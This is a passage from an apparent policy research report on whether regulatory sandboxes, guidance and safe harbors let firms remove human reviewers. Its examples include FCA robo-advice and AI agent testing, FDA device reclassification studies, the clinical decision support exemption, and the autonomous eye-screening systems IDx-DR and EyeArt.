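Despite the description, this was still prior approval, or close to it. The software gave its advice without human involvement, but the customer was supposed to wait for a person to check it before moving any money. This let the firm test the automated process without relying on the advice being right, but customers could ignore the instruction to wait.

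These checks fit the earlier prediction that a cautious regulator would first approve firms offering more human review than the law requires. The FCA's general rules did not require a human adviser. In the speech *Robo Advice* that October, FCA department head Ferguson (2017) explained that the main obligations on financial advice were the same whether a person or a computer gave it. Ferguson said that the regulator would judge automated advice by its results, and that the firm and its senior managers were responsible for them.

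### What happened after the tests

Under the same prediction, firms would then remove their reviewers in stages. The FCA has not published a record of whether the adviser checks ended with the tests. Its stated aim was to protect customers "during and after testing", so some checks may have continued. But a firm that left the sandbox with full authorization could probably have dropped them, unless the FCA had made them a condition of authorization.

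The firm testing end-to-end advice may have been EValue. This is a guess, because the FCA's report did not name the firm, but the FCA's announcement of the second group describes EValue's product as a "fully automated" service to help employees plan for retirement. EValue later launched a platform that could cut the time professional advice takes by 70 to 90 percent, according to a company announcement in Finance Derivative. An adviser would still be involved but would do much less of the work.

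Lloyds, one of the UK's largest banks, divided the work differently in its sandbox test. An algorithm recommended an investment, and staff helped customers through the process but could give only guidance, not advice. Customers could therefore talk to a person, but that person had no role in deciding what the software recommended. The bank was still testing this when the FCA published its ten-year review.

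Two other firms in the review went further. Molo planned to make mortgage decisions in real time without a broker or adviser, and launched as a digital lender. Gregory Pennington, which used to advise people about their debts by telephone, planned to fully automate advice for straightforward cases and now uses an automated platform. Gregory Pennington is the closest the review comes to showing software replacing people at an existing firm, but the review doesn't give the share of cases that advisers still handle. The FCA describes giving both firms feedback rather than supervising a sandbox test, so they may have automated with only informal guidance.

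The FCA has helped around 97 firms that wanted to offer some form of robo-advice. In the three years before the review, a significant proportion of applications in consumer investment combined software with people. If sandboxes steadily removed advisers, one might expect these hybrids to become rarer. Firms may have found that customers wanted someone to talk to, or that software could not handle unusual cases. But applications describe what firms intend to do, which may differ from what they do after launch.

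Between 2021 and 2025, the FCA also admitted a more ambitious product to its sandbox, an app from Count Finance. The FCA's list of accepted firms says the app makes a personal financial plan, carries it out automatically and changes it as the customer's life changes. The description does not mention a human reviewer, though the FCA could have required one during the test.

Fully automated advice also existed outside these tests. For its review *Automated investment services*, the FCA examined three firms whose customers did not deal with human advisers. It found that some of these services collected too little information about customers' debts and spending. Advisers sometimes intervened out of customers' sight without recording what they had done, so a service that looked fully automated could still depend on people.

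Suppose a customer has £20,000 in savings and owes £15,000 on credit cards. If the questionnaire has no question about debt, the software may recommend putting the savings into shares, when paying off the cards would be much better. An adviser who reads only the software's report, which omits the debt, might approve the mistake. Adding a question about debt would help this customer more than having an adviser review the report.

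The FCA's response was consistent with this. It told firms to collect better information, test the advice their systems produced and keep proper records, but did not tell them to have a person approve each recommendation.

### Testing AI with real customers

The FCA now runs a separate program called AI Live Testing, which it launched after the consultation summarized in *FS25/5* (2025). While the original sandbox mostly served start-ups that needed authorization, the new program has attracted large, already authorized firms, including NatWest, Santander, Barclays and UBS. Eight firms joined the second group in 2026, and the FCA (2026) says the tests include payments made by AI agents.

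The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* describes three phases of the program. The firm first discusses its system and the main risks with the FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI. They then examine how the firm plans to test and monitor the system. Finally, the firm uses it with real customers while tracking the risks they identified. The FCA may offer the firm individual guidance, or waive or modify a rule. It can also end the firm's participation at any time.

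The terms do not require a human reviewer. The FCA lists "human-in-the-loop" among the subjects for discussion and expects each firm to have "the right levels of oversight". One firm could therefore have a person approve an agent's payments beforehand, while another had a person review only a sample afterward. In 2017, the FCA described checks by advisers as the usual safeguard for automated advice. The new terms leave more room for review afterward, but they cover many more uses than advice, and the FCA could still require prior approval in a particular test.

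A firm that materially changes its use of AI must discuss the change with the FCA and could lose its place. A similar condition led Upstart to give up its no-action letter. But a bank has less to lose by leaving, because it is already authorized and could often continue under the ordinary rules.

### New expectations for AI agents

On November 24, 2026, the FCA partly ended its silence on agents by publishing *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions rather than only give information. Firms have to work out which of these activities need authorization.

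An agent that finds a cheaper loan and explains it to a customer could raise different legal questions from one that applies for the loan. A software update could turn the first agent into the second, and the company might not notice that the legal questions had changed. Albu notes the FCA's warning that some products may need authorization at launch and others later, as they develop.

The FCA also reminded firms that the business and its senior managers keep their obligations when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). That makes someone answerable for an agent's mistakes, but it does not require a person to approve what the agent does with a customer's money. A manager could meet the obligation by approving each payment or by making sure the agent works well enough without approval.

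The FCA wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). As with Robinhood's agents, this could mean a spending limit, which still lets payments go through without prior approval, or a requirement that the customer confirm each payment.

It is too early to know how firms will respond to these expectations. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation of AI Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027. If the evaluation includes the share of decisions that people approved in advance, measured both at the start of each test and some months after it ended, it will provide the direct measure that is missing for the firms of 2017.

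## Does clear guidance bring medical devices to market sooner?

Studies of fintech sandboxes mostly measure money raised, but economists who study medical devices can measure permission more directly, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records how long it takes to let each product onto the market. Most new devices are legally forbidden unless allowed, so a company cannot go ahead while the FDA is silent. Ariel Stern has studied the effects of the FDA explaining its requirements, and Parker Rogers has studied the effects of the FDA reducing them. Neither measured whether a person had to approve what a device did, so their work is only indirect evidence about human oversight.

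The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, and most of their makers only have to register with the agency. For a moderate-risk device in Class II, a company usually files a "510(k)", in which it argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A 510(k) doesn't usually require clinical data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016). High-risk devices in Class III generally need premarket approval, backed by clinical evidence. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies in which dealing with the FDA cost an average of $24m for a 510(k) and $75m for premarket approval. A markedly new type of device starts in Class III, though since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for a lower class. Companies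 make just under 30 such requests a year, compared with just under 3,000 510(k) clearances, according to *Beyond the 510(k)*.

### The cost of going first

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, studied how long high-risk devices approved from 1977 to 2007, such as coronary stents and silicone breast implants, spent in the approval process. The data also covered the finances and ownership of the companies that made them. The first device in each new category spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in approval than those that followed it, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones.

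Earlier research had found the opposite for drugs, where the first product of its kind tended to be approved faster. Drugs are fairly alike from a regulator's point of view, and the FDA has reviewed them for decades. General rules for clinical trials are harder to write for devices, because the same rules would have to suit both a pacemaker and a breast implant.

Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7 percent of the total spent to bring a high-risk device to market. The survey that Rogers cites put that total at about $94m, so the delay would cost at least roughly $6.6m. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a longer assessment also leaves a company fewer years to sell the device without competition, because a patent's term runs from the date of filing.

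Small companies seem to avoid going first. In Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014), an earlier version of the study, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. A small company can wait for a richer rival to find out what the FDA requires, then apply.

### New technology or missing instructions?

A pioneer might wait longer because the FDA has to learn how an unfamiliar technology works. Or the FDA might understand the technology well but not have decided which studies and tests it wants, leaving the company to guess. Guidance could quickly fix only the second problem.

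Stern could separate the effect of a new regulatory category from that of new technology because the FDA sometimes creates a new category for a device built on familiar technology. In 1985 the agency first approved implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock. From 1998 it gave some modified versions a new product code, the label it uses for a category. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* describes how these versions still faced a delay, even though the agency had been evaluating defibrillators for years. Across the whole sample, a device's technological novelty had little to do with how long its approval took.

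Stern then looked at nine types of device for which the FDA had published guidance on what an application should contain and how the agency would evaluate it. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. That implies approval took about 15 months before the guidance and nine after it.

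The time saved varied. FDAnews lists figures for four of the nine documents: 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, 5.5 for other stents inside blood vessels, 4.9 for catheter ablation devices and 2.8 for heart valves. With so few documents, one or two unusual cases could change the average a good deal.

Timing is also a problem, because a regulator often writes guidance after it has handled several applications and knows what to ask for. Reviews might have become faster by then anyway, because the staff had more practice. The defibrillators are partial evidence against this explanation, since years of experience with the technology did not prevent a delay when the category was new. But experience with the category could still matter, and it would tend to grow at about the time the guidance appeared.

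A faster review doesn't always mean an earlier launch, either. Suppose a company waits a year for guidance before starting its clinical trial, and the FDA then reviews its application six months faster. The device reaches patients six months later than if the company had gone ahead without guidance. Clear guidance could also require a bigger trial than the company had planned. Stern's result is strongest for companies that apply after the guidance is out and would have run much the same studies without it.

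Regulatory uncertainty can also slow products down before companies apply for approval. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process* used a 2007 FDA report on nanomedicine, medicine that uses extremely small particles and structures, to study how research findings became technical applications. It found that uncertainty slowed this step, especially for newer research topics, and attributed the slowdown to reduced business activity. Approval times would not include products that companies never developed.

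Quicker approval is not necessarily better for patients. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared the US with the European Union, which required less testing, and found that the stricter US requirements gave doctors and patients valuable information. In their model, US policy was close to optimal, while the EU would have benefited from more testing. Guidance can shorten delays without reducing testing.

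### Moving devices to a lighter class

Rogers studied a bigger change, in which the FDA moved whole types of device to a less strictly regulated class. In 1994, for example, the FDA moved daily-wear soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II but left extended-wear lenses in Class III. If patents on daily-wear lenses then rose by 20 a year and patents on extended-wear lenses by five, the estimated effect would be 15 a year. Cornelli and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for sandbox firms.

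The choice of comparison group matters because the FDA picks devices it considers safe enough for lighter rules. Rogers preferred to match each reclassified device type with the two never-reclassified types that had the most similar records over the previous five years. Two other comparisons, with medically similar devices and with devices the FDA reclassified later, gave broadly similar results. The groups had followed similar trends before the reclassification.

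In its 2023 draft, *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers) found that patents and FDA submissions rose by about 200 percent after a move from Class III to Class II. The 2025 version puts the increase at 140 to 315 percent, based on 12 moves that the FDA made on its own initiative. The number of companies submitting their first device of any kind rose by 600 percent, but from a very low base. A typical device type had attracted one such company every ten years, and after the move it attracted about seven in the same span.

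Submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, while patents rose gradually. Rogers suggests that some companies had already developed products, or were selling them in Europe, and had been waiting for a cheaper way into the US market. An AI company that had already built an autonomous version of its product could respond just as quickly if new rules permitted it.

Rogers left out the moves that companies had petitioned for. After those moves, patenting jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run increase was more than twice as large. Companies presumably ask for lighter rules where they have the most to gain, so a safe harbor that an industry has lobbied for may change behavior more than one a regulator offers unprompted.

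In 1996 and 1998 the FDA also moved many lower-risk device types, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, so they no longer needed a 510(k). Patenting rose by 62 percent, though the increase was not statistically significant in the preferred comparison. Surprisingly, the devices seemed to become safer. The 2023 draft reported that hospitalizations linked to them fell by 93 to 97 percent relative to similar devices, and the 2025 version puts the fall at 61 to 71 percent.

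### Lawsuits in place of approval

Rogers attributes the improvement to companies losing a legal defense. In the 1990s, many makers of Class II devices could defend themselves against injured patients' lawsuits by showing that they had complied with the FDA's requirements, which Rogers calls a "regulatory-compliance safe harbor". Makers of Class I devices had no such defense, so companies whose devices moved to Class I no longer had to go through the FDA's review but faced more risk in court.

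In Rogers's model, a company with full legal protection puts in exactly the safety effort that the regulator requires, x̄, because any more would cost money and earn nothing. Once the company can be sued, it does more than x̄ if

ψ < −EL × D′(x̄).

Here ψ is the cost of one more unit of safety effort, D is the damages the company expects to pay each year, and EL is the number of years the product will sell, discounted to today's value. This leaves out the cost of raising money. Suppose an extra test costs $100,000 and would cut expected damages by $30,000 a year, and EL is 5. The test saves $150,000, so the company runs it. If a legal cap on damages halved the saving to $75,000, the company would skip the test.

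The condition is easier to meet when the regulator required little to begin with. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, had criticized the 510(k) process as too weak to assure safety, so the threat of a lawsuit may have replaced a fairly undemanding check. Improving on a demanding check through lawsuits would be much harder.

Rogers tested the explanation in several ways. A company with $5m in assets can't pay a $50m judgment, so it has less reason than a large company to prevent the worst accidents, and safety did improve more at large companies. Devices that moved from Class III to Class II kept their legal protection, and their safety didn't change consistently, though there was some sign of more hospitalizations. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 other types of device from Class II to Class I. Most of these had already lost their protection in court, and their safety didn't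 change either, although many new companies began patenting.

After a device type moved to Class I, the chance that at least one of the companies' patents on it in a given year emphasized safety roughly doubled. Rogers's examples include a gas gauge with an alarm for excess pressure and a table for newborns with a safety barrier. Both are changes to the product, and a company that fears lawsuits over its AI could likewise spend the money on better testing or an automatic cutoff and still remove the human reviewer.

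### How solid are the injury figures?

In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler pointed out that manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's injury database in 1996, just as many devices were moving to Class I. Before then the counts were low for all devices, so similar trends in those years are weak evidence that injury trends for the reclassified and comparison devices would have stayed similar without reclassification. If the new reports raised the counts more for comparison devices than for reclassified ones, the reclassified devices would seem to have become safer even if nothing about them had changed.

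The 2025 version acknowledges that the new reports probably exaggerated the immediate fall. But reports from other sources, which the 1996 change did not affect, fell too. Product recalls also dropped by about half, starting roughly seven years after the move. Safety therefore probably improved, though it is uncertain by how much. Deaths are too rare to provide much evidence, since the average device type had only one every five years before the change.

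The dates also complicate the legal explanation, because the Supreme Court had already weakened the protection of Class II devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in June 1996. The devices that moved to Class I in 1998 may have had less protection left to lose than Rogers's account requires. Companies could have been slow to adjust to the ruling, but the overlap makes it hard to attribute all of the improvement to the change of class.

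Fiedler also doubted that the results would hold for other devices, particularly for moves out of Class III, because the types the FDA chose to move had very different profiles from those it left there. A regulator that removed requirements from the riskiest products could get a much worse result.

### Explaining, removing and protecting

Stern and Rogers studied different kinds of regulatory change, although both are sometimes read as showing that lighter regulation speeds up innovation. The guidance Stern studied left the requirement in place and explained how to meet it, while the moves Rogers studied removed the requirement or replaced it with an easier one. A safe harbor that also blocks lawsuits would differ from both.

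| Change | Requirement | Risk of lawsuits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on nine device types (Stern) | Stays, but clearer | Not studied | Approval about 40 percent faster |
| Class III to II (Rogers) | Lighter | About the same | Many more patents and new companies; no consistent change in safety |
| Class II to I in 1996 and 1998 (Rogers) | Removed | Higher | Some new companies; probably fewer injuries |
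| Class II to I in 2015 (Rogers) | Removed | About the same | Many new companies; no measurable change in safety |
| Safe harbor that blocks lawsuits | Replaced by the safe harbor's conditions | Lower | Neither study tested this |

A company might sell an AI that reads chest scans, with a radiologist approving each report before the patient's doctor sees it. If the FDA published guidance on how to test the AI together with a radiologist, the product might reach hospitals months earlier with the radiologist still in place. If the FDA instead stopped reviewing the product and left patients free to sue, the company could offer it without a radiologist but would have to weigh the damages it might owe for missed tumors. If the law also blocked those lawsuits, only the safe harbor's own conditions would be left to protect patients.

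Device law already gives companies legal protection in return for regulatory review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. To get that protection, a company must go through the FDA's most demanding review, at an average cost of about $75m. An AI safe harbor that offered similar protection in return for quarterly reports would require far less of companies.

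Blocking lawsuits can make sense when the regulator's review is good. Liability costs device makers up to 3.8 percent of their annual revenue, by one estimate that Rogers cites, and can discourage useful products. The 2023 draft also cites a study by Philipson and colleagues, which found that regulation and litigation together were less efficient than regulation alone. The argument holds only if the review is strict enough to serve the purposes of both regulation and litigation, which the 510(k) process apparently was not in the 1990s.

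### From implants to AI

Rogers's own results are a reason for caution about young technologies. The older a type of device was when it moved to a less strictly regulated class, the better its safety record afterwards. Moves from Class III to Class II had an estimated harmful effect on safety for devices that had been on the market for less than about 30 years, and a helpful one for older devices. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was about 63 years. These thresholds are rough, and for moves from Class II to Class I the link with age was not statistically significant under an alternative measure of safety. But the reasoning behind them is sound, because a written standard can cover most of the danger once engineers know how a product fails, and until then a premarket trial may reveal something new.

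Most AI products that generate text or take actions have been on the market for only a few years. Even in older categories, age could be a misleading guide to risk. Software has helped radiologists find tumors since the 1990s, but a new kind of model in such a product may cause failures the old software never had.

A heart valve also stays the same after a surgeon implants it, but a company can update an AI system overnight in every hospital that uses it. The approval trial will then have tested a version that nobody uses any more, and one bad update can harm patients in many places before anyone notices. Guidance written for one generation of models may be out of date by the next. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI. A company with an approved plan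 can make the planned changes without applying again each time. That may save more time than faster approval of the first version, which Stern measured.

Lawsuits may also put less pressure on companies that make AI systems than on those that make implants. One report in the FDA's database describes a spinal implant that broke inside a patient and had to be replaced, which left little doubt about what had failed. If an AI system misses a small tumor, the patient may not find out for two years, and it may be impossible to tell whether a radiologist would have seen it. Fewer patients would sue and fewer hospitals would file reports, so the legal incentive would be weaker and there would be less injury data.

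Published work on medical software is mostly about the difficulties companies face. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies Stern's distinction between unfamiliar technology and unclear application requirements to software in Europe. It identifies lack of knowledge as an obstacle to entering the market, especially for start-ups, which may have to pay for expertise they don't have. This finding fits Stern's that small firms rarely go first, but the paper doesn't measure how much sooner better guidance would get their software approved. Stern's estimates come from high-risk devices that needed premarket approval, whereas most AI devices in the US go through the 510(k) process.

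Start-ups also have few assets to lose in court, so removing approval requirements would leave many AI companies with little incentive to make their products safe. Rogers proposes requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at risk would set safety conditions. For AI, an insurer could require a clinician's prior approval, or charge less for a system that has a good safety record without it. But insurers need past claims to set a price, and a new AI product has none.

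## Have medical devices allowed to act without a clinician replaced clinicians?

Stern and Rogers measured how rules affect the arrival of new devices, not how hospitals use them. A hospital can buy a device that is legally allowed to work without a clinician and still have a clinician check its results, or hardly use the device at all. Under US law, some software falls outside the FDA's device rules as long as it leaves the decision to a clinician, while a few devices have passed the FDA's review and may act without one.

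### An exemption that keeps the clinician

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some "clinical decision support" software from the legal definition of a device. This software advises health professionals about their patients, for instance by listing suitable drugs for someone with asthma. Developers of the excluded software can skip the 510(k) process, which cost companies $24m on average in the survey that Rogers cites.

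FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions set by law. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use medical information, such as patient records and published studies. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, so software that advises patients does not qualify. The developer must also intend for the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation rather than rely primarily on it.

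A program that suggests a blood pressure drug for a 60-year-old with kidney disease can be exempt from regulation as a device if it shows the doctor the lab results and treatment guideline behind the suggestion and leaves the decision to the doctor. If it sent the prescription to the pharmacy itself, it would no longer be supporting a professional's decision. If it assessed the kidneys' condition from a scan, it would be a device even if the doctor carefully checked its work.

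The exemption therefore works much like a statutory safe harbor conditioned on a clinician's prior approval. But the conditions depend on the developer's intent, as shown by the product's design and labeling, not on how doctors use it, so a doctor who accepts every suggestion unread does not turn the program into a device. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason to deny the exemption to software for urgent decisions, where a clinician has little time to think. For other software, the exemption requires a clinician's approval but does not ensure that the clinician reviews the suggestions.

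### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA released its first draft guidance on clinical decision support software on December 8, 2017 (Federation of American Hospitals, *FAH Comments on FDA CDS Draft Guidance*, 2020). Under that draft, a developer could avoid review if clinicians could reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software. A program that applied a published guideline could easily meet this condition, but a machine-learning model that weighed hundreds of variables might not. In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, Evans and Ossorio (2018) asked whether the recommendations of such software could be explained in terms a doctor would understand.

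The second draft, in 2019, gave developers another way to avoid review. It sorted software into products that were not devices, devices the FDA would oversee, and lower-risk devices it would leave alone. The lower-risk group included some programs whose reasoning a clinician could not check, provided they dealt with conditions that were not serious and only informed the clinician's decision.

The final guidance of September 28, 2022 was stricter. The FDA dropped the middle group, as the National Law Review reported, and Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* notes that many products that would have qualified under the 2019 draft no longer did. To be exempt, a program now had to offer the clinician a list of options, so one that named a single antibiotic needed review even if a doctor had to approve the prescription. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the health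 committee, argued that some of these limits had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The FDA relaxed its position on January 6, 2026, and issued a further version on January 29. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency had not asked for public comment, which is unusual for a change of this size.

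The FDA still holds that a program giving one specific answer falls outside the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. A program may now suggest one antibiotic, or one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, for a clinician to review, revise and finalize. The FDA kept a limit on urgent uses, so a program may estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble without FDA review, but not the risk over the next 24 hours.

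This is enforcement discretion, so the agency could withdraw it. The clinician makes the final decision under all four versions, but how much choice the software leaves them has changed. A doctor choosing among three antibiotics has to think about how they differ, but can simply click to accept when shown only one.

### Were products designed to fit?

The best evidence that developers shaped products around the exemption comes from a law firm, Frier Levitt, which relays the criticism that the 2022 reading pushed developers to build artificial choices into their tools. For example, a program with a high-confidence result for one antibiotic might also list two that no doctor would pick. The incentive was strong, since adding a line to the screen could spare a developer FDA review. But this is a complaint about the rule, and nobody appears to have counted the products that changed.

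The 2026 revision offers a way to test whether programs listed several options to satisfy the regulator or because doctors wanted them. The regulator was probably the reason if these programs start giving one option while their underlying models stay the same, and doctors' preference was probably the reason if the lists remain.

The exemption may also draw developers of generative AI toward products that advise rather than act. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Developers may also be holding back because they don't know what evidence the FDA would want. In August the agency published a discussion paper that ranks AI functions by how independently they act, from providing information to fully autonomous action. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the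 discussion paper contains 26 questions and no proposed change in policy. A company with an autonomous product can't treat the discussion paper as permission, because a new device is forbidden unless the FDA allows it.

### IDx-DR and the eye exam

In April 2018, the FDA authorized an AI system called IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore, to make a diagnosis on its own. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A member of a clinic's staff photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. No clinician has to interpret the photographs.

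Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system at ten primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes and no known history of retinopathy. The clinics' existing staff took the photographs for the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes and scans of the retina's thickness, which a specialist reading center in Wisconsin graded. The researchers froze the software before the trial began, so they could not adjust it as results came in.

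The study had complete results for 819 people. The reading center found more than mild disease in 198 of them, and IDx-DR caught 173 of those. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The researchers adjusted the results statistically, partly because they had recruited extra people likely to have the disease. The adjusted sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it caught) was 87.2 percent, against a preset target of 85 percent. The adjusted specificity (the share of the others it cleared) was 90.7 percent, against a target of 82.5 percent.

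Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the reading center provided an independent standard. The missing results matter more than his connection to the company, because sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent if the software had been wrong about all 40 people whose reference images the center couldn't fully grade. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) found that accuracy in ordinary practice also fell once patients without a usable image were counted. But human examiners miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists caught between 33 and 73 percent of cases by the same grading standard.

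### Which clinicians does it replace?

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes, and 240 have more than mild retinopathy, about the same share as in the trial. If every photograph were usable and IDx-DR were as accurate as in the trial, it would correctly refer about 209 of them to a specialist and miss about 31. It would also refer about 71 patients with mild or no retinopathy, so specialists would see about 280 people.

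If all 1,000 patients had previously seen a specialist every year, the software would reduce specialist visits by 720. If only 200 had, it would increase them by 80.

The second case is closer to reality in many places. Guidelines recommend a yearly eye exam, but in research cited by *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, only 50 to 60 percent of Medicare patients with diabetes got one, and only 30 to 40 percent did in smaller health systems and low-income city populations. In a randomized trial called ACCESS, young people with diabetes either had an AI exam during their appointment or received the usual advice to see an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, compared with 22 percent of the other group, according to the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler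 Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*.

More patients may then reach a specialist. The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* (2026) describes a study that compared AI-screened patients with similar patients and found the AI-screened group more likely to see an eye specialist, particularly if they were African American. At one group of clinics that KFF Health News visited, AI exams found retinopathy in nearly a quarter of about 700 patients in a year, and the clinics referred those patients on.

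IDx-DR has therefore removed clinicians from one task, reading screening photographs, and has probably created work for them elsewhere. None of these studies counted specialists' jobs or hours.

### Getting paid for an exam nobody reads

US clinics bill insurers with numbered codes and struggle to get paid for a service that has no suitable code. The code for an automated retinal exam, 92229, took effect in January 2021, nearly three years after the FDA's authorization. Other organizations had to accept the exam too. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the American Diabetes Association supported it in its 2020 standards of care, and that the body that rates US health plans let them count it toward their eye exam targets.

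A billing code does not guarantee a good payment rate. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, initially rejected the value a medical association's committee had recommended, and its regional contractors set lower rates, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*.

Suppose a camera and software license cost a practice $15,000 a year, each exam takes $10 of staff time, and insurers pay $40 per exam. The practice would need 500 exams a year to break even. With only 300 diabetic patients, each examined once a year, it would lose $6,000 a year. If insurers paid $60 instead, the same practice would break even without any change in the FDA's permission.

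Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion insurance claims for codes created for medical AI (*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, 2024). Only two uses, analyzing scans for coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic retinopathy, had passed 10,000 claims, although the FDA had by then let more than 500 AI devices onto the market.

A newer study, *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), found that annual use of billable AI software among privately insured adults rose from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. Over those six years, about 8,300 people out of 16 million received a total of 14,133 services. Three-quarters of these were analyses of blood flow in the heart's arteries. All other services, including the retinal exam, totaled 3,558.

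These figures leave out a lot. Zhang and colleagues did not cover Medicare or Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, and neither study's data run past 2023. Clinics may also use the software without billing for it. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, but a clinic can have the system and rarely use it.

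*Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (2025) reports that nearly 5 percent of US diabetic patients have had AI screening, based on a study of records from 62 healthcare organizations. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* instead describes that figure as the share who had eye imaging of any kind, in which case the share examined by AI was smaller.

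Claims under code 92229 nevertheless come closer to measuring autonomous operation than any data available for banks or fintech firms, because each claim records a result that software produced without a clinician reading the image. Clinics use different codes when a person at another site reads the photographs. The automated share of claims under all these codes, calculated for each year, would show how far software was replacing human readers. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues reported that share.

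### A second autonomous eye exam

EyeArt, made by Eyenuk, does much the same job as IDx-DR. The FDA cleared it in 2020, and *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* lists both devices as approved for screening without human evaluation. Eyenuk reports a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 88 percent. These figures come from a different trial from IDx-DR's, so they are not proof that EyeArt is more accurate.

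EyeArt carries the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. The mark means that the product meets EU requirements, but it does not oblige a national screening program to stop using human graders. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that Heydon and colleagues tested EyeArt on 30,405 screening episodes from England's program, and that it caught 95.7 percent of the cases that needed referral.

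According to the same paper, removing the clinician also removes a steady stream of corrections, because nobody reads the images the system has cleared. The FCA's robo-advice firms could learn from the recommendations their advisers changed, whereas a clinic with EyeArt would have to send a sample of photographs to a specialist to learn what the software had missed.

### Sedasys and the anesthesiologists

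Specialists stood to lose work to Sedasys, a sedation machine from Johnson & Johnson. It gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and similar examinations, and monitored their breathing and oxygen. It did not use modern AI, but it automated part of a job that hospitals usually gave to an anesthesia professional.

An FDA advisory panel backed Sedasys in May 2009, on the condition that its labeling require a three-person team to be present, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. The FDA still refused approval in 2010, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*, and the company appealed. Europe and Canada approved it in the meantime.

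The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal. It argued that the company had too little safety data and that the machine had limited monitoring and could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness (Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*). The society's members would have lost income to the machine, but the last objection was serious. A patient can slip from light sedation into unconsciousness and stop breathing, and someone in the room then has to know what to do.

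The terms of the FDA's approval of Sedasys in May 2013 addressed much of this. According to Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013), the machine could provide only minimal to moderate sedation, to adults who were healthy or had mild disease, during two kinds of examination. Its operator needed training in how propofol affects the heart and breathing. The company would offer it only where an anesthesia professional was immediately available, and would run two studies of its use after approval.

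In the company's trial, patients on Sedasys had fewer and milder drops in blood oxygen than a control group given older sedatives, and 99 percent recovered within ten minutes. The control group did not receive propofol from an anesthesiologist, so the trial supported using Sedasys in place of the older sedatives but provided little evidence about whether it could match an anesthesiologist.

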